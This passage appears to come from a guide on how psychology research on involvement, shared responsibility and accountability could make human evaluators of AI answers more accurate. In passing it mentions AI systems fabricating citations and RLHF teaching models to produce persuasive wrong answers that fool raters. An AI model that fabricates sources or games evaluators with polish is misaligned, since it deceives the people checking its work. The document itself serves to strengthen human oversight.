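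An earlier shampoo study by Petty and Cacioppo suggests another limit to the effect of personal relevance. Attractive endorsers improved people's opinions of the shampoo just as much when it would be sold locally as when it wouldn't. Petty and colleagues later reasoned that the endorsers' hair may have looked like evidence that the shampoo worked. This fits Kruglanski and Thompson's view that people treat both sources and arguments as evidence. An evaluator with a stake in an AI system's answer may pay less attention to its confident tone but still trust its citations, because citations usually are evidence. If the system invented them, her motivation will help only if she looks them up.

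Relevance seems to weaken other kinds of cue as well. People watching a conversation tend to give too much weight to whichever speaker is easier to see. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983) reports two experiments with 146 students. Those with a personal stake in the issue relied more on the arguments, whichever speaker stood out. Outside the laboratory, Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, gave adults of various ages and levels of education a message about the risks of burning coal for electricity. Credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones only for people low in involvement and need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thinking). Verplanken combined these two characteristics, so the result cannot be attributed to involvement alone.

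### Outcomes, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly argued that researchers were using the word "involvement" for three different things. Suppose three people read an AI system's answer about whether a certain medicine is safe with alcohol. The first takes the medicine and wants to drink at a wedding on Saturday. Her involvement is outcome-relevant because the answer bears on something she wants. The second has campaigned against alcohol all his life. His involvement is value-relevant because the answer touches convictions that are part of who he is. The third has no interest in the medicine or alcohol but will have to give her opinion of the answer in front of colleagues, so her involvement is impression-relevant.

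Johnson and Eagly sorted 38 studies in this way. For each, they calculated, in standard deviations, how much more the involved people agreed with the message than the less involved people did. A negative number means involvement reduced persuasion.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
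| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Two studies measured both outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement, so they count twice. Outcome relevance had almost no average effect on agreement because it raised agreement with strong arguments and lowered agreement with weak ones, as in the experiments on exams. People whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of argument, though they resisted strong ones less. People concerned with the impression they would make were slightly less persuaded, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Johnson and Eagly suggest that such people keep to a moderate position because it is easier to defend to an audience whose views they do not know.

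The outcome-relevant results came mainly from one group of researchers. In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their collaborators, plus one by a researcher who had trained at the same university, the effects were 0.56 for strong arguments and −0.58 for weak ones. In other researchers' studies, they were 0.14 and 0.01. Johnson and Eagly found no difference in the arguments that would explain the gap, but could not rule out that the first group had made the issue feel more relevant or had left weaker results unpublished.

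The range of topics was also narrow. Sixteen of the 20 outcome-relevant studies used college issues, and 11 of those used the comprehensive exam. Carpenter's later meta-analysis gives broader support, but much of the evidence on relevance still comes from studies of students hearing arguments about exams.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that one account could cover both outcome relevance and value relevance. They argued that both make people think more, but that when values are at stake, existing convictions and knowledge bias that thinking towards rejecting the message. They had already said in 1986 that their usual predictions might fail for an issue "intimately associated with central values". Johnson and Eagly had considered this possibility and disagreed, because they saw value relevance as a different state of mind that no amount of outcome relevance could produce.

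Johnson and Eagly's own figures give the reply some support. If value relevance only made people close their minds, it should have lowered agreement with strong and weak arguments equally. It lowered agreement with weak arguments by 0.30 more, so the gap in agreement widened, as it does when people think about the arguments. Outcome relevance widened the gap by 0.57, but the strong and weak arguments in those studies also differed more in strength, by about 2.5 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 1.2 in the value studies. These comparisons are rough because many of the strong and weak arguments came from different studies on different topics.

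Differences in topic knowledge further complicate the dispute. Most of the outcome-relevant studies used issues about which students knew little or nothing, while most of the value-relevant ones used issues they knew well, such as abortion or the Vietnam War. Johnson and Eagly accepted that they could not separate the effects of knowledge from those of the type of relevance. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, separated them in two experiments. Outcome relevance made people respond more to argument quality, but only if they knew little about the topic. This held both in the first experiment, which relied on people's own reports of what they knew, and in the second, which varied their knowledge.

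On either theory, an organiser who wants evaluators to read closely should give them an interest in the outcome and avoid engaging their values. The man who campaigns against alcohol may examine the whole answer about the medicine carefully, but he will examine any part that says moderate drinking is safe most closely. He will probably catch some real errors there and also reject some correct statements. Johnson and Eagly left out messages that people already agreed with, so their figures do not show how he would treat a false claim that supports his cause. The myside bias that Gawronski and colleagues describe suggests he would be more lenient with it.

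Impression relevance might move ratings towards the middle of the scale or towards "both answers are about equally good". The effect might also wear off. Johnson and Eagly cite experiments in which people moderated their opinions before a discussion and went back to their old ones when the experimenter cancelled it. By their definitions, Chaiken's first experiment also involves impression relevance, since the students expected to discuss their opinions. Impression relevance is close to accountability, whose effects depend on what people know about their audience.

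Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, tried to measure value, outcome and impression relevance separately. They asked 283 students about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. The answers did fall into three groups. Outcome relevance was linked most strongly to seeking information about a topic, and impression relevance was linked to a tendency to adapt oneself to other people. Value and outcome relevance were both linked to more extreme attitudes, so the kinds are distinct but overlap. An organiser could adapt such a questionnaire to check whether a new way of assigning work had given evaluators the intended kind of stake.

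### What could give a paid evaluator a stake

A student who hears about an exam at her own university has something to lose. A paid evaluator reading an answer about Portuguese property tax usually does not, because a wrong answer would cause someone else to fill in the form incorrectly. A bonus for accuracy would give the evaluator a reason to be right, but it would not make the tax matter more to her. The suggestions that follow extend findings about students to a different kind of work, so an organiser would have to test them.

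**Rating answers one will use.** In the closest parallel to the free razor, an evaluator would submit questions from her own life, such as how to fix a fault in her program or which documents she needs to renew a visa. She would see two answers, choose the one she intended to follow, and report a few weeks later whether it had worked. The report would be useful in itself, since a visa office, for example, can catch mistakes she missed when reading the answer.

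However, she may not be able to tell which answer is right, since she needed to ask. She may also want one of them to be true. If she hopes to avoid a trip to the consulate, she will favour an answer that says she can apply by post. Her thinking may then be as one-sided as that of the parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent. The best questions are probably those where a mistake would have consequences for her and she has no preferred answer, such as which of two settings will stop her program from crashing.

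Personal questions also make audit items harder to use. An organiser can plant a known wrong answer about a stranger's visa without harming anybody, but an evaluator may act on a wrong answer about her own visa, so the organiser would have to correct it as soon as she had given her verdict. Because each evaluator asks different questions, experts would also have to check the answers one by one before anyone could compare evaluators.

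Questions that affect every evaluator would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a company is about to change how it pays its evaluators, moving a random half to the new system next month and the rest a year later. It could ask everyone to judge the same AI answers about the new system, some right and some wrong, and correct the errors afterwards. The company wrote the rules, so it knows which answers are right. This would repeat the next-year-or-later experiment without deceiving anyone, and could show whether the stake raised d′ or only shifted c. Everyone would have to judge the answers before the first group moved, because otherwise that group would know more about the system as well as care more about it.

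**Practitioners rating work in their own field.** A hospital pharmacist could judge answers about drug doses from a system that her own hospital will use. She knows enough to spot a wrong dose, and she has a reason to care because she will have to deal with the consequences on the ward. Hiring pharmacists does not by itself provide that reason, since a retired pharmacist rating the same answers for a distant company would not be affected by them.

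Relevance may help less here, since in the dissertation on topic knowledge it made no such difference to people who knew the topic well. Perhaps they already judged the arguments by their content and had little room to improve, which would be no cause for concern. But the dissertation also suggests that relevance may not affect firmly established attitudes, and practitioners have many of those. Johnson and Eagly discuss one study, on whether essay exams should replace multiple-choice ones, in which relevance made strong arguments less persuasive. They suspect that students trusted their own experience of exams over any argument. Similarly, a pharmacist who has always split a certain dose in two might reject giving it all at once, even if that is the correct answer.

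Outcome relevance has had its clearest effects on people who were forming an opinion about something unfamiliar. But the messages in those experiments were easy to follow, and people could see their faults without training. On a hard technical question, a newcomer with a stake in the outcome may read every line and still miss the error. It would make sense for organisers to give practitioners a stake in questions that are within their competence and on which their profession has no settled habit, and to leave known professional disputes to a panel with mixed views.

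Some stakes also give people a reason to judge inaccurately. The people at Mercor who write rubrics for their own professions may be helping to build a system that competes with them. Their livelihood depends on the outcome, but they might gain if the system stayed bad at their job. In the exam and razor experiments, an accurate judgment was useful to the person making it. An organiser who adds a stake should check that accuracy still benefits the people judging.

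Evaluators often rate one task after another without learning how their ratings are used. An organiser could tell them that the answers they approve this week will appear next month in the help pages they use themselves, and later show them the result. The message should name a specific effect that evaluators will soon see. Telling them that their work will shape the future of AI sounds important, but to each evaluator that effect may seem as remote as an exam ten years away.

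The message also has to be true. The students in these experiments learned only afterwards that the cover story was invented, but evaluators work for months and will notice if nothing ever changes. The truth may discourage them, though. If an evaluator supplies 500 of the 100,000 comparisons used to train a reward model, her share is 0.5%, and a single careless choice will have almost no visible effect. Shared responsibility could weaken her motivation even when the issue affects her. The message would probably motivate evaluators more in work where one judgment has a larger effect, such as approving a rubric that an AI judge will then apply to thousands of answers.

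In most such work the consequences fall on other people. Chaiken expected consequences for others to motivate careful thought too, and gave jurors as an example, but she did not test this. The students in her experiments and in Petty and Cacioppo's had something to gain or lose themselves. An evaluator might well care about a stranger who will follow a medical answer, especially if the task describes that person, but the evidence on exams and razors does not show how much.

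Letting evaluators choose their topics would be simpler, but they can like a topic that doesn't affect them. A chess enthusiast might enjoy judging answers about openings and spend longer on them, but nothing in her life depends on whether the analysis is right. She may also enjoy a clever idea and forgive an error in the moves that support it. Her interest comes with knowledge and favourite openings. If a company found that enthusiasts did better than other evaluators, it could not tell whether interest, knowledge or something else was responsible, a problem that Apsler and Sears avoided.

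A strong commitment can be even easier to mistake for a useful stake. A volunteer for a political party will read an answer about its tax policy more closely than almost anyone, and will say truthfully that the topic matters to her. A test set balanced between the two sides would show which kind of involvement she has. If she wants an accurate account because she has to explain the policy to voters, she should catch errors in both directions. If she is defending the party, she will catch only the errors that hurt it.

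## Giving one person responsibility for the verdict

An evaluator who cares whether an answer is right may still skim it because she believes several other people are reading it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When people share a task, each feels that less of the result depends on her. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to clap and shout, alone and in groups. Each person made less noise in a group than alone, partly because of poor coordination and partly because people tried less hard. They named this drop in effort social loafing.

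Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980), in *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, looked for the same drop in thinking. They asked students to evaluate an editorial that gave either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Some students believed that they were the only evaluator, and others that they were one of ten. Those who believed they shared the job reported less effort. Sole evaluators had more favourable thoughts about the strong version and a higher opinion of it, and they had more objections to the weak version and a lower opinion of it.

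Shared responsibility also affects how people combine several pieces of information. In *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985), sole judges used more of the available information than people who judged as one of several. A weighted sum of that information also predicted the sole judges' verdicts better, which suggests they applied their standards more consistently. An evaluator comparing two AI answers for accuracy, completeness and tone is doing similar work, and she may judge by tone alone if she expects others to cover for her.

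Responsibility, identifiability and having to justify a judgment are different conditions, though the first two are easy to confuse. A person can decide alone without anyone knowing who decided, and when ten people share a decision, the organiser can still know who gave each label. Potter (1998), in *Effects of Process vs. Outcome Accountability, Responsibility, and Identifiability on Solution Quality*, treated all three as separate factors in an experiment on problem solving.

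### When a personal stake makes up for being anonymous

Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom (1986), in *Effects of Personal Involvement*, varied both identifiability and personal relevance. Students wrote down their thoughts about a proposed comprehensive exam that either would or would not affect them. Some expected the researchers to see how many thoughts each person had produced, while others expected their thoughts to go into a common pool. Students who expected pooling wrote fewer thoughts than identifiable students when the exam would not affect them, but about as many when it would.

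A stake in the issue thus removed the loss of effort even though nobody could trace an individual's work. When evaluators have no stake, as with a stranger's tax question, an organiser may recover some of the effort by making each label traceable. But the experiment counted thoughts, and having more thoughts doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgment.

Relevance does not always prevent loafing. A later experiment found loafing on a thought-provoking, personally involving task to which each person could contribute something different. People seemed to match the effort they expected from their partners, since those who expected their partners not to loaf did not loaf significantly themselves. Personality matters too. Petty, Cacioppo and Kasmer reported in 1985 that people low in need for cognition loafed on a thinking task in a group, while people who enjoy hard thinking did not.

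### Three labels and a majority

Organisers of labelling work often collect several labels for the same item and keep the majority verdict. Suppose that one careful evaluator, who knows that the decision is hers, is right 80% of the time. Three evaluators who know about each other read less carefully, and each is right 72% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

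$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81.$$

Using three labels instead of one raises accuracy by one percentage point. If all three people had read as carefully as the sole evaluator, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time, so the drop in care removes nearly all the benefit of voting. If each person's accuracy fell below about 71%, the majority would do worse than the sole evaluator. These figures are invented, and the experiments on shared responsibility do not show how much accuracy an evaluator of AI answers would lose.

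The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the evaluators' errors are independent. Misclicks are independent, but a fabricated citation that looks authoritative to one hurried reader will probably fool the next. Suppose that one task in five contains a wrong answer so persuasive that it fools all three evaluators, and that on the other tasks each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each evaluator is still right 72% of the time overall, but the majority is now right on 97% of the ordinary tasks and none of the persuasive ones. That makes it right on about 78% of all tasks, which is worse than the careful evaluator.

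| Three evaluators, each right 72% of the time | Majority is right | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are right | Split verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 81% | 40% | 94% | 72% |
| One task in five fools all three | 78% | 78% | 74% | 90% |

A unanimous vote is a good sign when evaluators make independent errors, but it is a worse sign than a split vote when they share the same errors, because every persuasive wrong answer then wins three votes to none. An organiser who sent only the split votes to an expert would miss all of these wrong answers. She would also see much more agreement than before and might conclude that her evaluators had improved.

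Voting can also exaggerate evaluators' preferences before training begins. In the earlier example of reward modelling, evaluators preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 60% of the time. If three of them vote independently, the polished answer wins the majority about 65% of the time. Under the same idealised assumptions about training as before, with $\beta = 0.1$, the final system would give the wrong answer about 450 times for every right one, rather than 58. If the company instead trained on all three labels separately, the figure would stay at 60%. When most evaluators prefer the right answer, voting strengthens that preference too.

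There are still good reasons to have several people judge each item. People press the wrong button, overlook a "not" or get tired, and the votes of two colleagues will usually correct such mistakes. Disagreement may also be a sign that the question is ambiguous or the instructions are unclear, which a single label would hide. Repeated labels also help an organiser find an evaluator whose verdicts differ from everyone else's, though that evaluator isn't necessarily wrong and may be the only one who read to the end.

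How much redundancy helps depends on the rule for combining verdicts. In a safety inspection example from *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), each inspector independently spots a faulty part 70% of the time. If one report is enough to count the fault as caught, two inspectors catch it 91% of the time and three catch it 97.3% of the time. If a majority of the three must report it, they catch it only 78% of the time.

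However, a group that rejects an answer whenever anyone objects will also reject more right answers. The baseline evaluator in the earlier signal detection example accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The next table shows how three independent evaluators like her would do as a group.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
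| Majority of three | 90% | 50% | 1.26 | −0.63 |
| Accept only if all three accept | 51% | 12.5% | 1.18 | 0.56 |

Either rule makes the group better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as long as the errors are independent and nobody reads less carefully than they would alone. The choice of rule mainly determines how strict the group is. If each evaluator accepts half of the wrong answers, a majority vote catches no more of them than one evaluator does alone.

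### Checking after someone else

Inspection work provides much of the evidence on how people behave when they know someone else is doing the same check. Cymek ran two experiments on a task that resembled reading mammograms, with rare targets and slight time pressure. In each, about 20 people inspected images alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign of loafing by either inspector, despite having expected it from both. The pairs covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms.

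In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so in this case the marks seem to have saved time without an obvious loss. The teams again found more targets than people working alone.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews were less reassuring about letting people see a partner's results. In one, people checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In two other experiments, on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, people checked much less themselves if they saw a reliable partner's ratings, while those who did not see the ratings showed no such drop. The pairs still found more defects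 than individuals did.

These results complicate the finding that people work harder when they trust their partners not to loaf. Before a task begins, an evaluator may think it fair to match a hard-working colleague's effort. Once she has seen that the colleague's verdicts are nearly always right, she may think her own check is pointless. Telling evaluators that their colleagues are careful may therefore affect their effort differently from showing them the colleagues' answers.

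The usual measures of effort can also miss loafing. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards, alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images and missed five in the last. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched nearly the whole surface, took their time and rated their effort as high. The students working with the robot had apparently moved the cursor over the defects but looked less closely than those working alone.

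Hospitals have used double reading for real mammograms. According to Cymek, some studies found a small advantage for two readers, others found none, and one reported that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. When the second radiologist did not know the first one's diagnosis, detection was marginally better and false alarms were slightly more common. None of these studies measured effort directly, so loafing is only one possible reason for the modest gains.

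### Choices for an organiser

The easiest change would be to stop mentioning how many other people will label an item. Petty, Harkins and Williams did not test this, because they told every student whether the job was shared. Evaluators who are told nothing may assume that others are involved, especially if they have done similar work before. Telling an evaluator that she is the only one when she isn't would be a lie, and she could discover it by talking to a colleague.

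An organiser can make the claim of sole responsibility true by collecting only one label for most items. The money saved could pay for more time on each item or for more items. Training a reward model on thousands of comparisons already averages out some random errors, so a second and third label on the same pair may add less than they seem to. Neither a single label nor a majority vote corrects a mistake that most evaluators would make. The experiments support sole responsibility as a way to get closer reading, but they did not test whether a labelling budget is better spent on single labels or on several labels per item.

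Second labels could then serve as checks. A second evaluator would judge a random sample of items without seeing the first verdict. The organiser would have an expert settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements, since both evaluators can make the same error. The inspection studies come closest to testing this. In a simulated materials test that Cymek describes, people who expected a second inspector to follow them detected as many flaws as people working alone. In the plant and mammogram experiments, inspectors who could not see each other's results did not loaf either. But these people were looking for visible defects, and nobody was trying to talk them out of an objection.

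For difficult items, an organiser might want several opinions but have one named person decide. This would combine sole responsibility with other people's knowledge, but the sole evaluators in the 1980 experiment had no colleagues' opinions to rely on. A decider who starts with two confident verdicts in front of her is more like the second reader of the document. She should probably record her own verdict before reading the others, then say whether they changed her mind, although the experiments did not test that sequence.

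Evaluators could also divide the work, with one looking up the citations and another checking the reasoning. Cymek notes that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other's, and less on difficult tasks where they feel needed. Dividing the work should also make shared errors less common, because the person who opens a cited source no longer relies on how authoritative it looks. Someone would still have to judge the whole answer, since each part can pass its own check even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

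Audit items can be used with any of these arrangements, and the planted wrong answers may also keep evaluators alert when real errors are rare. People tend to miss things they rarely find, which is why airports project images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

A company could run a trial like the one described earlier to test the effect of sharing responsibility. Some evaluators would judge items that no one else judges, others would judge items that three people judge, and all of them would know which kind they have. The organisers should compare individual d′ first and the majority's accuracy second, because a majority can outperform a single evaluator even when each of its members has read less carefully. They should also count how often all three evaluators accept the same wrong answer, and compare that with the number expected if their errors were independent.

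## Telling evaluators they will have to explain their judgment

An evaluator who knows that she alone is responsible for a verdict may still expect that nobody will ask her about it, so an organiser can tell her that someone will. Experimenters usually do this in a sentence or two, for example by telling participants that they will explain their opinions to another student. Some people then look at the issue from more sides, but others adopt the other person's view or merely defend what they have already said. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research to find out which conditions produce which response.

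### The parts of accountability

Lerner and Tetlock separate four things that a single instruction can combine: another person's presence, being identifiable, being evaluated and having to give reasons. Rating work often includes some of these without the others. If software takes screenshots of an evaluator's desktop, someone may be watching her. Her worker number makes each label traceable, even if no one ever looks it up. A monthly score on audit items evaluates her work but doesn't require her to explain her choices. She needs to prepare an explanation only if a reviewer is going to ask why she preferred answer B.

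In many experiments, participants who expect to explain their judgments also sign their names and expect to be tape-recorded, so researchers cannot tell from the results how much of the effect comes from having to give reasons.

The evaluator's own expectations matter more than the organiser's rules. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) describes accountability as a state of mind in which a person believes that someone may assess her decision, that she may have to explain it, and that rewards or penalties depend on the result. No review has to take place. A rumour that a colleague lost her contract after a review may therefore have a large effect on evaluators, whereas a review policy on page 40 of a handbook will probably have none.

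### Thinking before taking a stand

In 1983 Philip Tetlock reported that students thought about political issues in more complex ways when they expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they did not know. When they knew the person's views, they shifted their own opinions towards them. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, extended this work with 325 participants and four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

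In a quarter of the conditions, participants were promised complete confidentiality. In the rest, they expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some learned nothing about this person's views, some learned that the person was consistently liberal, and others learned that the person was consistently conservative. Half the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked their opinions first. Those who expected a discussion knew about it before they began either task.

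Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who called capital punishment barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to connect such considerations, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other.

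| Expected discussion partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those facing a stranger with unknown views produced the most complex thoughts. They hardly moved toward the middle of the opinion scale, which would have been the safe choice. Their average complexity score of 2.05 was still below the level at which someone clearly states two sides of an issue.

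By contrast, participants who had already marked an opinion wrote simpler thoughts when they expected to discuss it with the same stranger than people who expected no discussion (1.39 against 1.64). Stating an opinion did not have this effect without someone to defend it to, since participants who expected no discussion wrote equally complex thoughts whether they marked their opinion before or after writing them. Tetlock and colleagues call this response defensive bolstering. They contrast it with preemptive self-criticism, in which people who have not yet committed themselves look for objections a critic might raise.

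When participants knew their partner's views, their opinions shifted towards those views only if they had spent five minutes thinking first. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to adopt the partner's view automatically to avoid thinking. Participants expecting a liberal wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, while those expecting a conservative wrote 1.49 liberal thoughts and 0.93 conservative ones. They seem to have prepared by imagining how the other person saw the issue, and partly persuaded themselves. Adjusting for these thoughts made the shift smaller but did not remove it, so some participants probably also wrote what they thought their partner would like. An evaluator who knows that her reviewer likes long answers may therefore work hard at a comparison and still reach the same judgment the reviewer would.

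It also matters whether people learn about the review before they read. In another experiment from 1983, Tetlock gave students evidence from a criminal case in different orders. Students normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and they still did so if they were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. Students who knew this beforehand did not.

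Rating software often asks evaluators to click on the better answer before they explain their choice. The 1989 results suggest that an evaluator who expects a review will use the explanation to defend her click. If she first notes the main points for and against each answer, she has no position to protect yet. The same problem affects the earlier suggestion that a named decider record her own verdict before reading her colleagues' verdicts. Doing so keeps her from copying them, but may make her slower to admit that they caught something she missed. A provisional verdict that she can change without penalty might reduce this problem, but these experiments didn't test one.

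### Whether complex thought is better thought

The four political issues had no right answers, so complexity scores cannot show whether anyone judged better. An evaluator can also see merit on both sides of a question when only one answer is correct. More direct evidence comes from a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, described in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and had more realistic confidence in them. The complexity of their thoughts statistically accounted for part of the improvement. According to Tetlock and colleagues, telling people that the task was important made overconfidence worse, which suggests that accountability does more than make a task seem important.

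Later work has not always replicated the gain in complexity. Ploger (2018), in *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain their views to a person they knew nothing about, while others were anonymous. The two groups did not differ reliably in complexity (p = 0.32). However, more of the accountable students dropped out (p = 0.007), which makes the comparison hard to interpret, because those who stayed may have been more comfortable with argument to begin with. This undergraduate thesis does not outweigh the earlier experiments, but it tested accountability to an unknown audience, the condition that is supposed to work best.

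Having to explain their judgments could also make evaluators drop out. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale) and more uncomfortable with the experiment, although they also enjoyed it more. An organiser who introduces reviews should count the people who leave or skip difficult items, because if the least confident evaluators quit, average accuracy may rise even though nobody is reading more carefully.

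### Whom the evaluator answers to

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience wants accuracy, cares how they reached their judgment rather than which judgment they reached, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock repeated the main points years later in an interview with Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, and added, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

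Each condition rules out an easier response than examining the arguments. A person who doesn't know the audience's opinion cannot copy it. She cannot bluff an audience that knows the subject, and charm and loyalty will not help her with one that wants accuracy.

Legitimacy works differently, because people who reject the audience's right to ask may not try to satisfy it. Lerner and Tetlock warn, in a review that Beck quotes, that such people may assert their own views more strongly or disengage from the task. A nurse who rates medical answers might accept questions from a doctor who explains that patients have acted on wrong answers. If a project manager with no medical training asks the same questions, and she suspects he wants a reason to cut her pay, she may write whatever will end the call.

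It is easy to keep the audience's views unknown in an experiment that lasts an hour, but evaluators may work with the same reviewer for months, compare notes with colleagues, and read guidelines that reveal what the company likes. After a few calls they will know that one reviewer dislikes bullet points and another never accepts an answer without a source. An organiser could rotate the reviewers and tell them to ask about both answers in the same way and to withhold their own preferences until the evaluator has explained her choice. Reviewers who never disclose anything cannot teach much, so they could explain errors after the evaluator has settled her verdict, as long as they discuss the facts of the case and not their own taste.

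### Answering for the method or for the result

Evaluators can be held accountable for how they reached a verdict or for whether it was right. For a long time most researchers preferred accountability for method. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two by having people estimate how likely others were to hold certain attitudes. People who were accountable for their procedure gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that statements they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. Accountability for results did not help. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and needs to know how.

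A much longer experiment found the opposite. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,850 people who spent ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update them at any time. All had 90 minutes of training in practices such as looking up how often similar events had happened.

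The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score counted activities that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training.

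To measure accuracy, the team used the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, a forecaster who gives probability $p$ to what then happens scores

$$(1-p)^2 + (0-(1-p))^2 = 2(1-p)^2,$$

so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is what someone gets by always saying 50%, and 2 is the worst possible. The next table gives the scores for each group's average forecast. The middle column converts the score into the constant probability on the right outcome that would have earned it.

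| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right outcome | Readings of their reasons that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

Accountability for accuracy led to better forecasts than accountability for process. Among individual forecasters, the two groups did about equally well on questions that opened early, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session, too short for people to try an approach, see it fail and change it. Even over the ten-month season, though, the average difference between individuals in the two groups was small, at 0.018 on the Brier score, and it was not reliable on another measure of error.

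The last column of the table is more worrying for anyone who plans to grade evaluators' explanations. The process group's reasons changed readers' minds more often, although the group's own forecasts were slightly less accurate. When a reader updated, her forecast improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. Since 85% of all updates were improvements, persuasive reasons helped readers on balance. In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to report them, but it was not the most accurate group. If reviewers reward evaluators for good explanations alone, the evaluators may learn to write convincing explanations for wrong verdicts, much as RLHF can teach a model to write convincing wrong answers.

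Chang and colleagues could test only one version of each kind of accountability, and they accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. In another comparison, a group with no accountability did much worse (0.411) than one held accountable for accuracy, but the researchers say the two groups were not well matched. The group with no accountability also got no feedback on its forecasts, so accountability may not explain the whole gap.

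Some of the conflict between these studies may come from the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgments in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Checking the dates in an AI system's biography of a composer is a simple task in this sense. Judging whether a legal argument holds together is closer to a complex one, because an exception in the third paragraph can undo a rule in the first.

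*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found a similar division. Neither kind of accountability led to reliably better performance overall, but outcome accountability had an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with more complex tasks, and process accountability had an advantage of 0.96 in the three with simpler tasks. Results still varied widely within both groups. Two raters from nursing decided which tasks were complex, and they gave the lowest complexity score to thinking up ideas for a new product. The published list of studies also gives one computer simulation the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying error. The pattern is plausible, but these problems make the exact effect sizes hard to trust.

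Sometimes process accountability makes no difference. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested whether having to justify the process would make people rely less on their memory of similar cases and more on explicit rules. It did not, and accuracy stayed the same. Such a shift would be a concern with experienced evaluators, who may recognise a bad answer because it resembles many earlier ones. If a reviewer accepts only reasons that fit a checklist, these evaluators might set aside a correct suspicion that they cannot yet explain.

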